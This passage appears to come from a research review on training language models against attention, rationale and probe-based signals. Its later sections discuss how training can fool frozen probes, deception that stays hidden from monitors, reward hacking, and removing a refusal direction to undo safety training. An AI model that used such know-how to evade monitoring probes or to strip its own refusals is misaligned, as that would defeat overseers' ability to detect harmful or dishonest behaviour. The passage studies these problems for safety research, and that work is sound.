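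Reich and Schultz therefore built a test in which the answer depends on the relevant object. They kept the question but changed the object's description, for example from a cat to a dog, so the correct answer changed too. UpDn got only 16.3% of these questions right. After training on corrected data, it got 64.4%, while its accuracy on the original questions rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%.

### Satisfying the loss in one layer

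Both kinds of failure can occur in the same experiment. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a transformer to tell positive from negative film reviews. For each training text, they had a human rationale, the set of words that people's annotations identify as the reasons for the label. The training loss is

L = L_class + λ · L_expl

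where L_class is the usual classification loss and L_expl is the mean absolute difference between the model's attribution and the rationale.

They used three attribution methods in the loss, one at a time: attention in the top layer; attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers; and the gradient with respect to each input word, multiplied by that input. They then examined every trained model with all three methods and with two that were never in the loss, ALTI and DecompX. If a model has really come to rely more on the rationale, the methods it wasn't trained with should show it too.

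The table gives AUC scores out of 100, where 50 means an attribution method ranks the rationale's words no higher than other words. The last row instead gives the average F1 score on four sets of reviews from other sources. The last column shows the results when Ferreira and colleagues forced the explanation loss close to its lowest achievable value.

| | No explanation loss | Loss on top-layer attention | Loss on rollout, forced low |
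|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| F1 on other reviews | 90.1 | 91.0 | 88.1 |

Applying the loss to the top layer's attention made it agree much better with the rationales. Agreement improved slightly for ALTI and hardly changed for the other methods. In a layer-by-layer analysis, only the top layer had changed. Because the lower layers mix information from different words, the top layer can attend to the "right" positions and still receive information from the "wrong" words. Pruthi and colleagues had produced a similar effect on purpose, but here it arose from a loss meant to prevent it.

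Performance on other reviews nevertheless improved by about one point on average. Much of the gain came from fewer bad training runs. On one set of film reviews, the standard deviation over 15 runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4. The model relied on the rationale about as much as before, so the improvement probably came from something else.

A loss on attention rollout is harder to satisfy by changing one layer, because rollout depends on all of them. In ordinary joint training, this loss barely changed even the rollout score, from 27.9 to 28.7. All five methods shifted toward the rationale only when the researchers forced the loss down. The model then did worse on other reviews than one trained without any explanation loss. When the researchers forced down the loss on the gradient-based method in the same way, the average F1 fell to 82.0.

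The study shows that a better attention map, a small gain in performance and the intended change in the model don't always occur together. It doesn't show that relying on sensible words makes a model less robust, because forcing the explanation loss almost to its minimum is an extreme requirement, and words outside the rationale can carry useful evidence. The study also covers only one task and one pretrained model.

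In a broader study, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four language models on 14 versions of text classification tasks, with and without a loss on the last layer's attention. The results varied. On average over three runs, the loss helped BERT and GPT-Neo on 6 of the 14 versions, Pythia on 7 and ModernBERT on 8. The improvement was consistent across runs in only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task version, five of which used BERT.

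The largest gain they highlight was in BERT's F1 score for detecting arguments, which rose by 14% on topics it had not seen in training but only 1% on familiar ones. ModernBERT and the other two models had no consistent gain from the loss on this task. All four models have at most 160 million parameters, so these results don't show what would happen in models with billions. Larger models have more layers in which words can mix before the top one, which is a reason to repeat Ferreira and colleagues' test on them.

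### What a convincing study needs

These cases suggest four controls. The easiest is to repeat the training with random targets, as Shrestha and colleagues did. If the result is the same, the content of the targets didn't cause it. For Attend-and-Excite, one could move the latent by the same distance in a random direction, or raise the attention to an irrelevant word such as "and". Some missing objects would appear anyway, because changing the latent is partly like choosing a new seed. New seeds alone might repair up to about one in eight failures, going by Chen and colleagues' count for pairs of animals, so a method should be credited only with repairs beyond what new seeds achieve.

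Random targets can show that the real ones matter, but not that the model uses its input as intended. Testing the latter requires an attribution method that the loss didn't use, preferably one that covers the whole model. Another attention map from the same layer would have missed the problem that Ferreira and colleagues found. Likewise, if the loss optimizes the output of a frozen probe (a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations), that output is no longer independent evidence.

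Attribution methods have their own errors, so the study should also remove the relevant input and observe whether the output changes. One common measure, sufficiency, keeps only the rationale r of a text x and compares the model's probability for a label j:

suff(x) = p_j(x) − p_j(r)

If the probability of "positive" is 0.90 for a whole review and 0.95 for the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone, the score is −0.05. A score near zero means the rationale alone is enough for the prediction. But Kamp and colleagues found that this score poorly predicted whether training on rationales would help. They concluded that it measures how the rationale interacts with the surrounding words more than how informative the rationale is.

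Removal can also mislead because it creates strange inputs, such as ungrammatical fragments, on which a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. Replacing the relevant object, as Reich and Schultz did with the cat and the dog, avoids much of this problem because the input stays complete. A model that uses the input must then change its answer.

Training can target removal scores. VisFIS trains on pictures with regions removed, so its good results on such pictures are partly guaranteed. Ying and colleagues tested whether scores of this kind could predict accuracy on data with a different distribution, and found that they predicted it no better than ordinary accuracy did.

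Finally, success has to be measured by something outside the model. For a picture, this could be an object detector or people who don't see the attention maps. The user study by Chefer and colleagues, which had 65 respondents, meets this condition. Their CLIP scores meet it only partly, because Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from another version of CLIP, and the two versions may share weaknesses.

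For a classifier or a question-answering model, the outside measure is accuracy, but one test set isn't enough. Shrestha and colleagues recommend also reporting training accuracy, because learning to use the picture shouldn't make a model much less accurate on its training data. Accuracy on ordinary data can also reveal damage that doesn't show in the maps. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf's classifier, for example, lost accuracy while its relevance maps improved. Researchers should choose the strength of the loss and the length of training without looking at the final test results, because both choices had a large effect on some VQA-CPv2 scores.

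## What does this show about steering models through their internal representations?

Attend-and-Excite has advantages that similar methods for other models often lack. The attention weights it adjusts help to compute the picture. Its correction affects only that picture, because the network's weights don't change. Anyone can see whether the result contains, for example, a frog. When researchers try to make a language model more honest or less harmful, the signal usually comes from a probe, and the correction often permanently changes the model's weights.

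### An attention weight and a probe reading

An attention weight lies on the path from the prompt to the picture, even though changing it sometimes has no lasting effect. A probe reading need not lie on the path to a model's output. Researchers fit a probe to a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. For an activation h, a linear probe computes

z = w·h + b

and reports the property if z is above zero. The model doesn't use w, b or z to write its answer.

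Suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the later layers use only the first number. If both numbers tend to be high in dishonest answers, a probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 can detect dishonesty well. Subtracting 4 from the second number lowers z from 2 to −2, so the probe now classifies the answer as honest, but the answer doesn't change.

The gradient of the probe's score z with respect to the activations h is w. This links probes to activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it generates text. If that vector is a multiple of w, steering is equivalent to a gradient step on the probe's score. Steering changes the answer only if later layers use that direction, and an accurate probe doesn't prove that they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution in drawing conclusions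 from the presence of information in a network.

Locating information in a model doesn't show where to change it either. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the place where a fact seemed to be located in a language model poorly predicted where to edit it. One possible reason is that several layers contribute to the same fact, so an edit in one layer can override what another supplies. Park and colleagues' scores did predict which heads mattered in an image generator, but the researchers knew this only because they changed the heads.

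*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) concludes that changing a model's internals will probably involve gradients and training. Finding a direction that tracks reward hacking (earning reward in an unintended way) is already hard, and editing those internals precisely is much harder.

### Temporary and lasting corrections

Any such signal has the form g(h_θ(x)), where x is the input or latent, h_θ(x) is the activation that a network with weights θ computes from it, and g is the probe or other readout. Test-time optimization changes x or h but leaves θ fixed, so even if the correction fails for one picture, it doesn't change what the attention maps indicate for the next.

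Training changes the parameters θ, which changes the activations for every later input. Researchers fitted g to the old activations, so the same value of g may now mean something different.

This can happen even when the signal plays no part in the training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested probes on a language model during reinforcement learning with a reward for coding. The score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, the score fell only to 0.792, so refitting avoided about half of the drop. The comparison doesn't show whether the remaining drop means that information disappeared.

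Other kinds of training do less harm to probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes from a base model still work on reasoning models distilled from it, even though the representations rotate. A measured change in the representations therefore doesn't mean that a probe has stopped working.

Training on the signal itself adds a further danger. Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) attributes it to a feedback loop in which each reading determines an update that changes the activations behind the next reading. Byrnes argues that the human brain partly avoids this because it stores beliefs and desires separately. Compassion, he says, depends on reading our beliefs about a friend's suffering, but the resulting reward directly changes only our desires. Language models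 have no such separation. Byrnes concedes that even a system with this separation could learn to repeat a bad action that the detector happened to miss.

By this criterion, Attend-and-Excite closes the loop only while it generates a single picture.

### Frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests a lasting correction in which only probes provide guidance about the desired behavior. The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which lacks a mechanism for refusing harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal behavior. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

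They first fitted harmfulness probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from an existing dataset. Then, at each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probe scored every token of its answers. With a single probe, the loss is

L = mean over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ)

The first term is zero once every z is −1 or lower. The second term compares the model's predictions with those of the original model on ordinary instructions, which limits unrelated changes.

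With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept helping with harmful requests. StrongREJECT, an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how harmful an answer is, stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type.

This is because the activations for harmful and benign answers moved together toward the probe's safe side. Suppose the probe's reading z is 2 for a harmful answer and −2 for a benign one, which gives probe losses of 3 and 0. If training lowers both readings by 4, they become −2 and −6, and both losses are zero. The two readings are still 4 apart, so a new probe with its boundary at −4 would separate the answers as well as the old one did.

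In the other main version, the researchers kept training the probe after every update of the model, using the same labeled answers. In the example, this would move the boundary to −4 and bring the harmful answer's loss back to 3, so shifting everything at once would no longer help. In the actual experiments, refitting also rotated the probes by up to about 90 degrees.

With refitting, harmfulness dropped substantially, and the models kept at least 95% of their original average score on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The tests had only 485 questions in total, so they could miss a small loss of ability.

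Honesty also improved on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, to 0.70 with a set of 16 nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on this same benchmark, which inflates the results somewhat, but a gain of 16 to 28 points on 100 prompts is too large for that to explain entirely.

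The probe loss doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, and this shows in the harmfulness results, where at most 1% of the answers at the selected checkpoints were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were broken or repetitive text, especially from Mistral. Such text is harmless, so it lowers the StrongREJECT score, but it is a poor substitute for a refusal. But after the honesty training, answers stayed coherent and challenged false premises, for instance when a prompt demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed.

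Developers' usual safety training can depend heavily on a single refusal direction in the activations, so removing that direction can undo much of that training. The lack of refusals made the models trained with refitted probes less vulnerable to this. Removing such directions raised the ordinary Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed theirs by only −0.03 to +0.07.

### Does the property remain detectable?

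The researchers fitted linear probes from scratch for both trained versions and tested them on held-out examples from the same labeled datasets. The table gives the AUC at the best layer for each model.

| AUC of a fresh linear probe | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Trained with single linear probes | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
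| Trained with sets of 16 nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Newly fitted probes could also detect the property after training against frozen probes, with an AUC of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama in the single-probe version. Refitting the probes therefore mattered for the models' behavior, but the property stayed detectable either way. On harmful requests from an independent dataset, the AUC was at least 0.93 after training with refitted probes.

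These figures show less than the paper's title suggests. The answers in the main test came from existing datasets, not from the trained models, so a high AUC shows that a trained model still represents harmful text differently from benign text, but not that a probe would catch the harmful answers the model still gives. A fresh probe may also respond partly to the topic. In a harmless "bomb" recipe, it gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

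For dishonesty, the near-perfect AUC comes from examples in which a model had instructions to deceive. On the MASK prompts, where the behavior had improved, a fresh probe reached an AUC of only 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained ones. Training lowered the AUC only slightly on these prompts, but the probe was already a weak monitor on the original model.

The training was also short, with 50 steps of 16 answers each, or 800 answers in total. When the researchers fitted a new harmfulness probe from scratch after every update, some later layers did become harder to read, though the best layer changed little.

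### Using a probe to choose examples

A probe can guide training without any gradient passing through it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this with Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. They used a frozen probe to select the least toxic reply as the preferred one and the most toxic as the rejected one. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, to make preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. For comparison, they also selected replies with a classifier that reads only the text.

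| Who picked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic. Training on pairs chosen by a text classifier reduced toxicity slightly more than training on pairs chosen by a probe. But it also made toxicity much harder to detect in the activations, even though that training never used them. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training on pairs chosen by a probe favors preserving the distinction that the probe detects.

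If the result holds up, keeping probes out of training doesn't guarantee that they will work afterward. The fall in probe scores during reinforcement learning on code is consistent with this. But Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

They also tried the direct approach, adding the frozen probe's toxicity estimate to the loss:

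L = L_text + λ · p_probe(h)

Here L_text is the ordinary loss for imitating text, in this case toxic comments. Training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the probe term and to 35% with it. The probe used in the loss had an AUC of 0.942 after training with the term, compared with 0.974 without it, but a retrained probe reached 0.973. As in the larger study, a gradient through a frozen probe had little effect on behavior, and a new probe could still detect the property easily.

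### Deciding what training should teach

Interpretability can also help before training starts, by showing what a dataset is likely to teach. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training with a reward r and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model π₀. The best solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

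where x is the prompt and y the answer. Suppose that two answers are equally likely at first and equally useful, but one is more cheerful, and the reward gives it 2 points and the other 1. With β = 1, training makes the cheerful answer e, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other.

If nobody meant to reward cheerfulness, one can subtract a score s for it, such as a probe reading:

r′ = r − λs

If s = 1 for the cheerful answer, s = 0 for the other, and λ = 1, both answers get a reward of 1 and stay equally likely.

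Bhalla and colleagues compare this reward shaping with three other methods. The first removes the examples or words that carry the unwanted trait. The second steers the activations toward the trait during training. The steering already produces the trait, so training is less likely to build it into the weights, and developers can switch the steering off afterward. The third, inoculation prompting, does the same with an instruction that asks for the trait during training.

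To test the four methods, researchers planted traits such as overconfidence, or a habit of mentioning goblins, in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B. All four could reduce the planted traits, though removing individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as formality.

They also used interpretability to predict how a real dataset, Dolci, would change the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each of the model's activations as a combination of a few recurring patterns, called features. They compared how common groups of features were in preferred and rejected answers. These differences explained about 90% of the variation in how the features changed after training (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompts were less accurate (R² = 0.58).

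The analysis revealed examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on safety. Ai2, a research institute with an open training pipeline, similarly reports that the interpretability company Goodfire traced a loss of safety to individual preference examples. One of Goodfire's founders co-wrote *Anatomy of Post-Training*, so the company has an interest in the method's success.

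Using a probe to inspect and filter data keeps the probe out of the loss. Reward shaping includes a reading from the model's activations in the reward, so it may have the same problem as other methods that train against probes.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning compared

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares steering with fine-tuning on Mistral, using the same pairs of harmful and benign answers. At every dataset size, fine-tuning gave a better balance between low harmfulness and general ability than either of two steering methods. One steering method adds the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer, and the other moves activations into a region that probes classify as safe. Steering would often be the safer choice if it worked as well as fine-tuning, because it leaves the weights alone. Training against refitted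 probes also beat DPO on smaller datasets, and the two were about equal with 5,000 pairs.

Bhalla and colleagues tested steering and prompting as aids to training, trying to keep the model from learning to overuse bold type, tables and emoji from Dolci. Removing the relevant words from the training signal and shaping the reward worked most consistently, and better than steering or inoculation prompting. Results also depended heavily on which tool they used to detect the style.

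Steering has done better on narrower tasks. PASTA, for example, edits the model's attention to highlighted instructions. These are a simpler target than an abstract property like harmlessness because the user has already marked the text that should matter, so the method doesn't need to find an internal direction.

None of these studies compares steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same task with equal effort on each. They do show that a direction can work well enough for a probe and still make a poor steering vector. The researchers fitted their probes and steering methods to the same kind of data, yet got better behavior from training that didn't prescribe how the weights should change.

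### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". As Byrnes summarizes the argument, developers should train a model only on its outputs and use interpretability tools only to examine how it produced them. Training against such a tool teaches the model to defeat it, so developers can no longer see the model's reasoning where they most need to. Byrnes also quotes an earlier version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

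The argument is strongest if one thinks of the tool as a test set. Suppose a probe detects deception, developers train against it, and the reading falls. The model may have become honest, or it may still be deceptive in a way the probe no longer detects. The probe can't distinguish these cases, and the outputs may look fine in both. A commenter in the discussion of Nanda's post, described below, adds that developers who train on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but that once they have trained on the activations, they have nothing beyond those to check.

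Neel Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, replies that all training optimizes some stand-in for what people want. He sees no fundamental reason to allow stand-ins based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Some goals may even be easier to specify through internals, such as having a model act for the right reasons and not only because it detects that someone is watching.

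Nanda also questions how much this kind of training would damage interpretability. Interpretability is a collection of tools, and training that breaks a linear probe may leave others intact. It also isn't settled that these tools work as a test set, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts. He argues that nobody knows how harmful or useful the technique is, and that research can find out. He doesn't claim that developers should use it on their most advanced models.

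One of Nanda's critics expects companies to use any helpful method until somebody proves that it hides bad behavior, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda thinks the engineering difficulties make early adoption unlikely, but another commenter estimates that the necessary changes would take a few days.

Nanda also made a prediction in his post that the Zurich and Tübingen experiments tested. He worried more about probes that developers regularly retrain than about frozen ones. He reasoned that developers could probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, whereas repeated retraining would push the model toward representations that no probe can easily read. He also expected retraining to make the technique more effective.

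He was right that retraining helps and that a new probe works after training against a frozen one. The loss of readability he feared from retraining hardly appeared, but he predicted that it would happen eventually, and 50 steps on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters can't rule that out. When the researchers fitted new probes from scratch, some later layers were harder to read than before, which is a small sign of the loss he feared.

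Some proposals might avoid the conflict. For example, *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) describes a plan to split the training gradient into meaningful components and apply only some of them, instead of penalizing a detector's reading. Its author doesn't know whether this makes enough of a difference.

The experiments so far favor Nanda's case for research over a blanket prohibition, because the results depended on details that the general argument for prohibition doesn't cover, such as whether the researchers refitted the probe. They provide much less evidence about the case that worries Mowshowitz, in which a model deceives consistently. People can recognize a toxic reply or a bomb recipe without a probe, and MASK compares a model's statements with what it says when nobody pressures it. Researchers would have no such check on a consistently deceptive model. A reliable internal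 signal would be most useful for training in that case, but it would also be hardest to notice if the signal stopped being reliable.
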